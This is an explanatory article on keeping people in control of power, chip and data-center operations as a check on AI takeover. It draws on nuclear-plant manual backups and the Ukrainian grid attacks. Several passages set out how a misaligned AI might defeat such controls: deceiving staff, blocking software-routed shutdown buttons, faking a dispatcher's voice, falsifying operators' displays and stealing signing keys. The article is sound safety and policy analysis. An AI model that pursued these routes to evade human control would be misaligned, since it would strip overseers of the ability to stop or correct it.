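# Keeping People in Control of Power, Chip and Data-Center Operations as a Safeguard Against AI Takeover

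## What the strategy proposes and why AI systems depend on people

Keeping people in control of power, chip and data-center operations is a proposed safeguard against a takeover by artificial intelligence. AI systems need electricity, specialized chips, and data centers with extensive cooling equipment, and people still operate and repair almost all of this infrastructure. The strategy would deliberately preserve some of that dependence, so that an AI system that turned against people would still need them to keep its machines running.

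A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The cause can be ordinary. TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, which reports the views of technology-policy scholar Milton Mueller, describes a system that exploited a loophole in the rewards its designers had set. Misaligned systems are more worrying when they are more capable. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control that people can no longer reverse, and *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in *Science*, counts an irreversible loss of control among the risks of autonomous AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) says that policymakers in America and Europe now pay more attention to the subject.

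Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how an AI might cause human extinction by nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they concluded that the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. They judged that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The strategy of keeping people in physical jobs concerns the fourth requirement, whereas most work on AI safety concerns the other three.

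### The chain of physical needs

A large data center draws its electricity through transmission lines, substations and transformers, and when a storm brings down a line, a utility line worker repairs it. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat inside the chips, so the building needs constant cooling, and an air-conditioning technician maintains the chillers and pumps. When servers break down, a data-center technician replaces the dead parts.

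An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) says data centers and power grids depend on the constant work of electricians, utility crews and field service workers. It argues that AI should be used in that maintenance work because more than 45% of American infrastructure is in poor or mediocre condition. Anyone who wants to keep people in these jobs will be arguing against others who have good practical reasons to automate them.

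Replacement chips come from fabs, the factories that make semiconductors. *The Silicon Leash*, an essay on a personal blog, puts the cost of an advanced fab at $20–40 billion and the building time at three to five years. Such a fab prints its finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine produces the light by firing 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and hitting each one twice with a laser. ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. The equipment maker's field service engineers install and repair such machines at the fab, and the fab's own process engineers adjust the settings at each step of production.

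The chain starts with raw materials such as high-purity quartz, rare earth metals and neon gas, and miners have to dig up the quartz and the metal ores. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there cannot. Likewise, someone has to be on site to climb a telephone pole and replace a fiber-optic cable. These jobs are scattered across the world, so an AI system could not gather all the people it needed in one place.

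AI systems depend partly on what people know. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines and textbooks remain, and he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. *The Silicon Leash* makes a similar point by comparing the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC with its Korean rival Samsung. Both buy the same ASML equipment, yet in 2025 more than 90% of TSMC's most advanced chips worked, against about half of Samsung's. The essay attributes the gap to decades of unwritten experience. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because Samsung had also moved to a new transistor design at that generation. Cotra's reply to the general argument is that companies can train AI on this unwritten knowledge, since doing so would be profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could recover much of it by trial and error.

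The links also break at very different speeds. A data center that loses grid power shuts down once its batteries and generator fuel run out, but one cut off from new chips could run for years on the chips it has. A human chokepoint is a physical task that AI systems need done and that only people can do or are allowed to do. How useful a chokepoint would be in an emergency depends on how quickly its link breaks.

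Nobody knows how many people the whole chain requires. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and she would like someone to map the chain in detail and track the number as it falls. The number matters to her because it is far more plausible that a misaligned AI could coerce or recruit a few hundred people than control a million.

### When AI would no longer need people

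*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines what it would mean for AI systems to stop depending on people. AI is self-sufficient if a set of AI systems and the machinery that supports them could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The machinery includes the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry. This is a demanding standard because the AI systems would have to repair existing power plants and buildings and, to grow, mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and build new data centers.

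Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency covers deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI system could run power plants through robots, but people still build and maintain the plants. If everyone died, the system might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. It would be capable of self-sufficiency but not yet self-sufficient. The whole strategy depends on this gap between what AI could do and what people have handed over to it. Cotra cautions that a system in that position might still find an inventive way to keep running, and she doubts that rules or custom would delay automation of the AI industry for more than a couple of years.

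She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of her writing and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it will never exist.

Cotra's main reason is that companies are automating physical and software work at the same time, while AI is getting much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. She suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, and better AI could make them useful. She also expects financial incentives to encourage this automation, since demand for AI chips already strains TSMC's capacity.

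Lee's main reason is that physical technology takes a long time to build and spread. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where Starship's sidewalk robots were delivering lunch to students. The robots worked, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They still haven't, although the company has grown a good deal. A robot that could replace a human worker would be much harder to build than a delivery robot. It would need hands with something like human touch, and it would have to keep working for years, because a factory can't use a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week. Even with a good prototype, Lee estimates that it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of robots.

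Lee and Cotra disagree much more about AI's physical capabilities than about its intelligence. Lee had already said that the necessary cognitive abilities could arrive within ten years, so fast progress in software does little to prove him wrong. Both would instead watch how many humanoid robots factories make, what they cost, how good their hands are, and how easily they can be repaired. Cotra also thinks it possible that very advanced AI could bypass robots by developing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee does not rule that out but thinks it could take decades. If such machines came quickly, reserving jobs for people in power plants and fabs would achieve little.

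Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. If that happens, human chokepoints will persist for decades without any rule requiring them, because keeping them costs little. The case for deliberately protecting them is strongest if Cotra's forecast is right, but the pressure to automate would also be strongest then.

Lee and Cotra agree that well before robots can do everything, perhaps a decade or more before, an AI system could in principle direct people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee hopes that people would refuse. But this possibility makes people who supply only manual labor a weaker safeguard than people who also have knowledge and are willing to refuse. Cotra also accepts that AI systems might take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical work.

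### Reserved tasks and manual overrides

The strategy has two forms. A reserved task is a job that the rules require a person to do, so the system stops if people stop working. A manual override lets a person take control from an automated system or stop it, but it works only if someone acts.

Suppose a data center runs a misaligned AI, and its cooling pumps wear out from time to time. If replacing them is a reserved task, only a human technician may do it, and the owner keeps no robot on site that could. If the data center instead has a manual override, robots may replace the pumps, but a person can walk into the electrical room and open a breaker that cuts off power from the grid, the batteries and the backup generators together.

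| What people do | Pump repair reserved for people | Robots repair pumps, people can open a breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies or leaves | The pumps fail and the servers overheat and shut down | Nobody opens the breaker, and the data center keeps running |
| Staff see the danger and respond | They refuse to make repairs, and the data center runs until enough pumps fail | They open the breaker, and the data center stops at once |
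| Staff suspect nothing | They keep replacing pumps, and the data center keeps running | They leave the breaker alone, and the data center keeps running |

Deception, shown in the bottom row, defeats both designs. If an AI system hides its aims, people will replace its pumps as they would for any other customer. Reserved tasks work best when people are dead, driven out or on strike, while overrides work best when people are present and alarmed. A data center could use both designs.

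Reserved tasks involve a tradeoff over how often people must perform them. If the machines need human work every hour, they will stop soon after people withdraw, but a snowstorm or labor dispute will also stop them, along with any hospital or bank that relies on them. Requiring human work only every six months makes accidental shutdowns unlikely but gives little protection in a crisis. An override disrupts daily operations less, but it may sit unused for years, until the staff no longer know how to work it or whether it works.

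A rule reserving a task for people also binds the company that owns the data center, not the AI system inside it. If capable robots are idle nearby, a misaligned AI could use them once it stopped obeying the law. The rule therefore protects people only to the extent that it keeps the robots from being built or installed, which is also Cotra's point about deployment.

### Who has proposed what

The idea of a human override dates back at least to Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, who mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep thinking machines subservient. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quotes the remark, notes that Turing had little faith in the idea, and says that switching the machine off will not work. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence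 Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, calls for governments to build the capability to halt dangerous AI activities.

A 2026 proposal on safety levers in the energy sector gives more physical detail and treats electricity as one imperfect layer of defense among several. Before a very large data center connects to the grid, its owner would have to disclose its customers and whether it will train or run the most advanced AI models, and outside auditors would check the answers. Further capacity could depend on compliance. In a declared emergency, authorities could cut electricity to particular sites, an authority that some shutdown bills would write into law. The sites would also keep physical shutdown controls that people can operate even if the building's software has failed or an attacker has taken it over.

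Grid operators already restrict customers' electricity use for other reasons. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, can make cryptocurrency miners cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. During the Texas winter emergency of February 2021, the state's grid operator disconnected about 10,500 megawatts of customer demand to save the system. These cases show that a utility can interrupt very large loads, but neither involved a customer that was trying to prevent it.

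The proposal argues that physical controls make an AI takeover harder. An AI system that could take over through software alone might act at once. If it must also secure backup fuel, win over or deceive the staff, and get past restart procedures that need a person on site, it has to prepare for longer, which gives people more chances to notice. This seems right, but the proposal concedes that batteries, private gas turbines and data centers abroad could all defeat a cut in grid power, which is why it would extend the rules to backup generation. The plan consists mostly of overrides, and the manual restart comes closest to a reserved task because a stopped data center stays stopped until a person starts it.

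Under a separate proposal, institutions such as chemical plants and hospitals would hold drills to prove that they can run for 72 hours without their AI tools. Named staff would have the authority to switch the AI off. The drills would test whether people could actually override the AI and take over its work.

Advocates of reserved tasks are harder to find. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested something similar in *d/acc* (2025), where he argued that the world should be able to impose a temporary "soft pause" on large-scale computing. In one version, AI hardware would run only while several international bodies renewed their approval every week. But these approvals would be digital signatures, so an AI system that stole the signing keys could produce them itself. It could not use stolen keys to do physical work such as replacing a pump.

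Other writers describe the dependence without proposing to protect it. Mueller cites the need for robots, factories and energy sources as a reason to doubt that a misaligned AI could quickly take over the physical world. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. *The Silicon Leash* estimates that advanced AI will need the human chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, and recommends that people use that time to negotiate an agreement with AI on running the economy. No one appears to have published a full plan for which physical jobs to reserve, how often each should require a person, and who would check that machines had not taken over the work.

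## Manual controls and hardwired backups in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have spent more than thirty years deciding how far a plant may rely on computers for protection and which controls people must still be able to work by hand. Their rules are probably the most detailed existing model for a manual override. But regulators wrote them for accidental faults, and some would be much weaker against a deliberate attack.

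### Why identical channels can fail together

A reactor's protection system monitors temperature, pressure and other measurements, and shuts the reactor down if they leave a safe range. Designers install several copies of the system, called channels, each with its own sensors and power supply. If a sensor breaks in one channel, the others still work. This redundancy protects well against random equipment failures.

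Redundant channels protect poorly against design mistakes. If every channel runs the same program, they all contain the same bugs, and conditions that trigger a bug in one will probably trigger it in the others at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables several supposedly independent systems at once.

Concern about common failures predates digital protection systems. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guide that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use to review digital systems, says that the agency's predecessor asked reactor makers in early 1969 to look for such failures. With analog equipment, reviewers could usually assume that any common failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion or wear, according to an earlier manual prepared for the NRC. Maintenance crews have a fair chance of noticing corrosion,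 but a software bug can stay hidden for years until a particular combination of plant conditions triggers it.

The NRC lets a plant rule out common-cause failure by testing alone only if the testers have tried every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic, which is practical only for very simple devices. A device with just 40 on-off inputs has about a trillion combinations, so trying each one once at 1,000 tests a second would take 35 years, without considering their order.

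### From the sensor to the falling rods

In a typical pressurized-water reactor, the most common kind, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The electromagnets draw their current through circuit breakers, and a person can trigger an emergency shutdown, or trip, by opening them. The rods then fall into the core under their own weight within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons.

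| Stage | What happens | Software in a digital plant? | Does a directly wired manual switch depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | An instrument turns pressure, for example, into an electrical signal | Sometimes | No |
| Comparison | Each channel checks the signal against a limit | Yes | No |
| Voting | The system orders a trip if enough channels agree, often two of four | Yes | No |
| Breaker | The order cuts the current to a coil, and a spring opens the breaker | No | Yes |
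| Rods | The electromagnets lose power and the rods fall | No | Yes |

The operator's switch connects at the fourth stage. Wires run from the control room to the breaker, so the switch works even if the comparison and voting software has crashed. A designer could instead connect the switch to the protection computer as one more input. The switch would look the same to the operator, but a fault in the computer would disable it. The NRC therefore tells its reviewers to check that manual controls connect downstream of any equipment that the shared fault could affect.

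Other safety equipment is harder to separate, because computers and people both need to command the same pumps and valves. In the European Pressurized Reactor (EPR), a large French-designed plant, EDF Energy places the computers on a level above the sensors, the switchgear and the modules that manage priority between commands. If manual and computer commands both pass through such a module, the manual control is no more independent of the computers than the module is.

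Hardware can share faults too. On February 25, 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey sent a signal to shut down the reactor, but neither breaker opened because the release mechanism in each had stuck. An operator used the manual switch about 30 seconds later, and the control rods fell. The switch worked because it also powered a second coil in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody noticed then because an operator had shut down the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

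### The American policy

The NRC's commissioners adopted a four-point policy in 1993. *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* requires a company that wants to use a digital protection system to first assess the system's vulnerability to common-mode failures. The company must then analyze each such failure alongside every accident in the plant's safety report. If a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a diverse backup, which is a second way to perform that function using different technology, so that one fault cannot disable both.

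The fourth point requires the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers and different in design, so that operators can start critical safety functions themselves. A single control must start a whole function, so that nobody has to open valves and start pumps one at a time. Today's reactors have five such functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, closing off the containment building, and keeping that building intact.

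NRC staff had wanted these controls to meet the strictest quality grade and to be hardwired, meaning they would work through dedicated circuits without software. The commissioners dropped the quality demand and reduced the demand for hardwiring to general guidance, leaving staff to judge case by case whether hardwiring was practical.

Thirty years later, they revised the policy. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners on behalf of the staff to let companies use risk calculations, which might show that a plant could do without a diverse automatic backup. The industry's trade association wanted to apply the same approach to the manual controls. The staff disagreed, arguing that without independent displays and controls, a common-cause failure of the digital system would leave operators unable to run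 the critical functions.

The commissioners approved the change in May 2023 and kept the requirement for manual controls, but they added an exception. Under the final text in Veil (2023), *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control*, an applicant can propose "a different approach" if the plant's design is equally safe. Veil's memo also confirms that the manual controls still do not have to be hardwired, so an American plant could meet the requirement with a second computer system, as long as a shared bug is unlikely.

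The NRC guide turns the policy into tests. A common failure does not count as a significant risk if it adds less than one in a million per year to the chance of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the chance of a large early release of radiation. Manual controls count as a backup only if they are in the main control room and operators have written procedures and training for them.

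The NRC is trying to make digital upgrades easier. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that draft guidance from November would remove wording that plant owners had read as requiring the agency's prior approval to replace a reactor protection system with a digital one. The NRC says that reading was mistaken. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a much larger proposal from July 2026 that would let owners use risk calculations to show that a change needs no prior approval. The proposal would also let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria without a separate exemption. Those criteria include the basic American rule on diversity in protection systems.

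Neither proposal abolishes manual controls, and digital equipment may well make plants safer overall, since it can test itself and is often more reliable. But older American plants have a lot of analog equipment just because of their age. As owners replace it, plants will lose their hardwired protection unless someone deliberately keeps it.

### Britain's non-computerized backup

British regulators pressed harder for hardwiring. EDF, the French state-owned utility, and the reactor builder AREVA proposed the EPR for Britain, where EDF is now building two at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. All the control and safety systems in the original design ran on software. They used two technologies, but the same company had originally developed both, so both might contain the same errors. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also objected to the systems' complexity and the number of connections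 between them, according to a review of its own influence on the design (ONR, 2024).

Regulators in Finland and France found the same weakness and issued a joint public statement with ONR. ONR suggested a hardwired backup as one possible solution, and EDF and AREVA added one to the revised design. Finland's EPR at Olkiluoto has one too. At Flamanville in France, where the design was further along, EDF instead duplicated some safety functions across the two existing computer systems. ONR accepted the British design after the designers lowered the reliability they claimed for the computers, added the hardwired backup and high-grade manual controls, and made some network links one-way.

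The backup at Hinkley protects the reactor automatically, even if the software fails and nobody in the control room reacts, so it is not mainly a way of keeping people involved. A plant benefits from having manual switches as well, because a person using one can respond to a danger that no designer anticipated.

The backup also needed support that did not depend on software. Control cabinets need cool air, and EDF's British subsidiary later concluded that some of the ventilation needed a diverse backup and its own non-computerized control system. Manual controls for a data center's pumps would likewise be of little use if software still ran the ventilation in the room that houses the control equipment.

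ONR calls the change to the control systems significant and says it took more work than EDF and AREVA had expected. The change needed extra building space and cooling, but ONR estimates that the control and ventilation changes to the safeguard buildings added less than 2% to the concrete in the main construction contract. EDF could have argued under British law that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit, but it never did.

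Building such a system is slow, partly because few companies still make one. ONR's inspection report *Hinkley Point C* (2024) describes the French company TechnicAtome testing a trial version on a first-of-a-kind platform it had designed specially for the plant. The final version still needed full factory tests. The inspector was satisfied overall but raised an issue with a software tool that generated checksums, short codes for tracing test scenarios and reports. So even a system with no computer in it can depend on computers while engineers build and check it.

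### What a manual backup is worth

Simple arithmetic shows why regulators want a different kind of backup, not just another copy. Suppose either of two digital channels can shut down a reactor, and each fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million times.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance of a shared failure is 5% of one in 1,000, or 5 in 100,000. The chance that both channels fail separately is less than one in a million, so it hardly affects the total:

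0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

The pair fails about 50 times as often as it would if the two channels failed independently. A third identical channel would barely help if the shared fault disabled it too. Even a manual backup that fails one time in ten cuts the overall chance of failure tenfold, because the operator's switch does not share the software's faults.

The last column of the table shows what happens if an attacker disables all the software. The last row adds a hardwired automatic backup with an assumed failure rate of one in 1,000.

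| Protection | Chance of failure with accidental faults only | Chance of failure if an attacker disables all software |
|---|---|---|
| Two digital channels | About 5 in 100,000 | Certain |
| Two digital channels and a manual backup | About 5 in a million | 1 in 10 |
| Two digital channels, a manual backup and a hardwired automatic backup | About 5 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |

With only the manual backup, the attack makes failure almost 20,000 times as likely. Making the software ten times more reliable would improve the first column but leave the second unchanged. Operators who want their plant to survive an attack should therefore spend their money on the backup, even if the software already appears highly reliable.

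The 5% is only an illustration. Dorman says experience is too limited to give confidence in any estimate of how often digital common-cause failures occur. NRC staff instead use deliberately pessimistic values, and in the most cautious version, analysts assume the common failure has happened. That assumption produces the same figures as the attack column, so the NRC already has a method for part of the problem.

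The table also assumes that the backups fail independently of the software and of each other. This is doubtful for the manual backup, because operators have to know that something is wrong before they use it, and they get much of their information from screens.

### Time and information

Regulators count on a manual action only if people can do it in time. The 1990s policy, as the National Academies reproduce it, accepts manual actions from the control room if "time and information are available to the operators." The current NRC guide requires the applicant to show that operators can act soon enough to limit the accident, and to confirm with human-factors methods that the action is "both feasible and reliable." It sets no minimum number of minutes. In practice, analysts calculate how long the plant has before it is damaged and compare that with how long crews take to act, for instance in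 a simulator.

The EPR's safety case assumes that operators do nothing useful from the control room in the first 30 minutes of an accident, and nothing elsewhere in the plant for the first hour. Operators may well act sooner, as they did at Salem, but the plant has to withstand the accident even if they don't. Some accidents need a response within seconds, so the backup for those has to be automatic.

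Operators can lose much of the available time to bad information. According to the NRC guide, they may need longer to correct a partial failure than a complete one. If only one part of the emergency cooling system starts while the display wrongly shows that everything is working, the crew has to discover the problem before fixing it, whereas the problem is easier to see when nothing starts.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how badly this can go. Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor tripped automatically within seconds. A relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, letting coolant escape. A control-room light went out because the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

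About two minutes into the accident, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, as they should have. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the coolant. They had been trained to avoid filling it completely, and they had no instrument that directly measured the water level in the reactor. They concluded there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling within a few minutes. The reactor was actually losing coolant. It took more than two hours for anyone to close a second valve and stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

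The automatic system responded correctly, and the operators made the accident much worse by overriding it. They were licensed, present and trying hard to protect the plant, which makes this an awkward case for anyone who wants to rely on overrides. The policy's requirement for independent displays therefore matters as much as its requirement for controls.

### Facing an opponent that can plan

In the NRC guide, "CCF" always means a common-cause failure due to a hidden design defect. Cyberattacks fall under other rules. Unlike a bug, a misaligned AI trying to defeat a plant's protection could study the defenses, choose when to act and attack several of them at once.

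The rule about where to connect a manual control carries over almost unchanged, because a switch downstream of the software works whether the software has crashed or an attacker has taken it over. The same test would apply to the data-center breaker that people might open to stop a misaligned AI. If the button sends a request through the building's control software, the software can block it. A handle that mechanically opens the breaker avoids that problem, provided the software cannot close the breaker again.

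The American standard for diversity applies less well to attackers. Two programs by unrelated companies probably do not contain the same bug, so one can back up the other, but an attacker who gets into both networks could still disable both. Technical guidance for the NRC ranks types of diversity by technology and gives analog equipment alongside digital equipment as its example of fundamentally different technologies. This is the only type of diversity worth much against an AI that is very good at finding software flaws. The current NRC guide also says that diverse parts of one system should not share maintenance tools whose failure could affect both. This would also help against attackers, since a technician's infected laptop could reach every system it services.

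ONR now considers protection against cyberattacks reason enough for Hinkley to have a hardwired backup, although that was not its main reason for asking for one. ONR says the backup would stop a fault from escalating if attackers compromised the computers, and that without it EDF would have to spend far more on protecting the software. In a later review of a small Rolls-Royce reactor, ONR singles out a hardwired protection system as an exemplary way to reduce the danger from cyberattacks. Hardwired equipment is still vulnerable to anyone who can physically reach it or persuade a technician to disconnect it.

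The probabilities carry over least well to deliberate attacks. Engineers normally multiply the chance that the protection fails by how often the plant needs it. If an emergency comes once in 100 years and the protection fails one time in ten, they expect both together once in 1,000 years. An attacker could cause the emergency and disable the protection at the same time. The NRC guide treats a false activation of equipment as the start of an accident, but it does not require analysts to assume that another accident is already under way. That is sensible for rare, unrelated faults, but an attacker would look for that combination.

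An attacker could also target the operators' judgment. At Three Mile Island, one misleading light and a misunderstood water level led a crew to reduce the cooling that the reactor needed. An AI system that controlled the ordinary displays could mislead operators on purpose. Independent instruments would give the crew a way to notice, but the crew would then have to know which of two conflicting sets of readings to believe. Drills in which the main screens are wrong would probably help operators more than extra switches.

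Reactors also have an advantage that much other infrastructure lacks, because gravity drops the control rods and stops the chain reaction once the breakers open. The core still produces heat, at first about 6% of its full power, and needs cooling for days. That is why most of the five critical functions concern what happens after the rods have dropped. Shutting off a data center is more like dropping the rods, since chips need no cooling once they have no power. People running an electricity grid without its computers would face a task more like cooling the core, because they must keep making the right decisions for hours or days.

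## Restoring power by hand after the cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid

After cyberattacks in December 2015 and December 2016, Ukrainian engineers had to run part of an electricity grid without its computers. Both times they restored power within hours by operating the equipment by hand. Few other cases show so clearly how a manual override performs when an opponent has taken over the control system. The attackers were people, not AI systems, and the US government attributes the 2015 attack to Russian state hackers.

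### Three companies lose control in 2015

A distribution company takes electricity from the high-voltage transmission grid and delivers it to homes and businesses. Its substations contain transformers, which lower the voltage, and circuit breakers, which connect or disconnect each line. Control-room operators open and close the breakers remotely through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.

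In 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian distribution companies, two in the west of the country and one around Kyiv. SANS, which trains security specialists, and E-ISAC, which shares threat information among North American electricity companies, reconstructed the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). They found that the attackers emailed infected documents to office staff, stole passwords and had access for more than six months before they cut power. A firewall separated the office computers from the control systems, but the attackers got past it through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently required only a username and password.

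At about 3:30 p.m. on December 23, an operator at Prykarpattyaoblenergo, a power company in western Ukraine, saw his cursor move by itself, click to open a substation's breakers and confirm the command. He could not regain control of the mouse. The attackers then logged him out and changed his password. This account comes from Kim Zetter's reporting for Wired, which Low (2016) reposted as *Implications of the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid*.

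About 225,000 customers lost power. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) puts the lost load at more than 130 megawatts. Early counts of the affected substations were too low. SANS and E-ISAC gave a minimum of 27 for all three companies, although Kyivoblenergo, which serves the area around Kyiv, had reported 30 of its own. The *Precursor Analysis Report* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2022) gives at least 57.

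The attackers used malware to get in and to slow the recovery, but they opened the breakers with the companies' own control software, as an operator would. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* explains that a distribution grid keeps delivering power if its control computers fail, unless something changes the position of the breakers. Losing those computers does, however, make a blackout much harder to end.

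Control-room staff tried to lock the attackers out. At 4:10 p.m., operators at one company disabled the administrator account the attackers were using, but the attackers switched to another. The operators then shut down the whole control system and finally the remote-access connection. The companies had to give up their own remote control to stop the attackers from using it. Whitehead and colleagues report that one company cut off remote access only in time to save a single substation.

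The attackers had also prepared for the recovery:

| What the attackers disabled | How it slowed the recovery |
|---|---|
| Operators' accounts and screens | Operators could not close breakers from the control room |
| Converters that passed commands to equipment in at least 16 substations | Remote commands could not reach the breakers even from a clean computer |
| Files on workstations and servers | Staff lost their view of the grid |
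| Backup power for servers and a telephone exchange | Computers and phones failed during the emergency |
| Customer phone lines, which they flooded with fake calls | Customers could not report where the power was out |

Kyivoblenergo said the fake calls slowed its response because, without working screens, it relied on customers' reports to find the outages. SANS and E-ISAC thought the attackers more likely made the calls to frustrate customers. The attackers left the breakers intact.

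### How crews closed the breakers

The companies sent field staff to the substations, where they switched equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers again. The reports on the attack give little more than that outline, but ordinary switching practice fills in the steps:

1. **Take local control.** A worker turns a selector switch from "remote" to "local" so that the breaker ignores commands from the control room. Otherwise an attacker could reopen the breaker as soon as someone closed it.
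2. **Inspect the equipment.** The worker notes which breakers are open and looks for damage. Protective relays, the devices that detect a dangerous current and trip a breaker, must be working. Nobody can be repairing the line.
3. **Coordinate by telephone or radio.** A crew at one substation cannot see what is happening at the far end of a line. A dispatcher collects reports from all the crews, marks them on a diagram and tells each crew what to close next.
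4. **Close the breakers in order.** Crews first restore the high-voltage supply, then the transformers, then the lines to customers, a few at a time. After hours without power, heaters and refrigerators all start together, and reconnecting everyone at once could trip the breakers again.

The selector switch gives reliable protection only if it physically interrupts the remote signal. In some modern substations, "local" is a setting in a digital controller, and an attacker who controls the controller might be able to change that setting. A reactor's manual switch that runs through the protection computer has the same weakness.

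The telephone is another weak point, because crews trust the dispatcher's voice and an AI system that could imitate it might give them false orders. A company could reduce this danger by using code words or having crews call back on a separate radio system, but it would need to arrange that before the emergency.

Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all its customers by 6:56 p.m., less than three and a half hours after its outage began. SANS reports that the companies took three to six hours to restore power, while Zetter reports one to six.

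### Months without automation

The companies took much longer to regain remote control. The attackers had overwritten the permanent software in the substation converters, and the manufacturer could not repair them, so the companies had to replace them. According to Idaho National Laboratory, workers were still operating breakers by hand more than two months after the attack. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, add that the companies did not trust their networks enough to return to normal operation.

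A US government team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organizations and reported in CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, first published in February 2016, that all three companies were still running "under constrained operations." Customers had electricity, but without remote control, someone might have to drive to a substation to deal with a routine fault that an operator could otherwise have handled in a minute. SANS also warned that running a grid without a central view of it carries its own risks.

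The team advised other companies to plan for a breach in which attackers use a company's own control system to make its equipment unsafe. The team was thinking of human hackers, but a company worried about a misaligned AI in its control room would need much the same plan.

### A transmission substation in 2016

The next attack hit Ukrenergo, the national company that runs the high-voltage transmission grid. At 11:53 p.m. on December 17, 2016, its 330-kilovolt Pivnichna ("North") substation outside Kyiv lost all power. According to the statement in UNIAN's *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named*, the city's distribution company lost 144.9 megawatts of load and the surrounding region's lost 58 megawatts. Ukrenergo's head, Vsevolod Kovalchuk, said the total was about a fifth of Kyiv's nighttime consumption.

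Kovalchuk said staff quickly switched the equipment to manual control, began restoring power 30 minutes later and finished within an hour and 15 minutes, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). This fits C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017), which reports that power returned at 1:05 a.m.

One transmission substation carried more load than all the distribution substations hit in the 2015 attack combined. Attackers can therefore do a lot of damage at a single important site, but recovery is also simpler because crews have fewer places to reach. Ukrenergo kept all its automated facilities under local control until the investigation ended, so it must have had enough people to run them that way for a while.

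In 2015, the attackers moved the cursors by hand. They attacked at least 17 local dispatch centers in about an hour, which Whitehead and colleagues take as evidence that they worked as a team. In 2016, the attackers used malware that could do the switching automatically. The security company ESET named it Industroyer and found that it could send commands directly to substation switches and breakers in the standard formats they use. With such software, an attacker does not need a person for every control room, and a capable AI system would not need anyone at the keyboards.

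The 2016 attack could have been much worse. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* summarizes a 2019 analysis by Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos, who concluded that the attackers had wanted to damage equipment when the engineers restored power. The attackers had a tool for disabling protective relays made by Siemens. If it had worked, the engineers would have reconnected transmission equipment that no longer had protection against excessive current, and any resulting damage might have taken months to repair.

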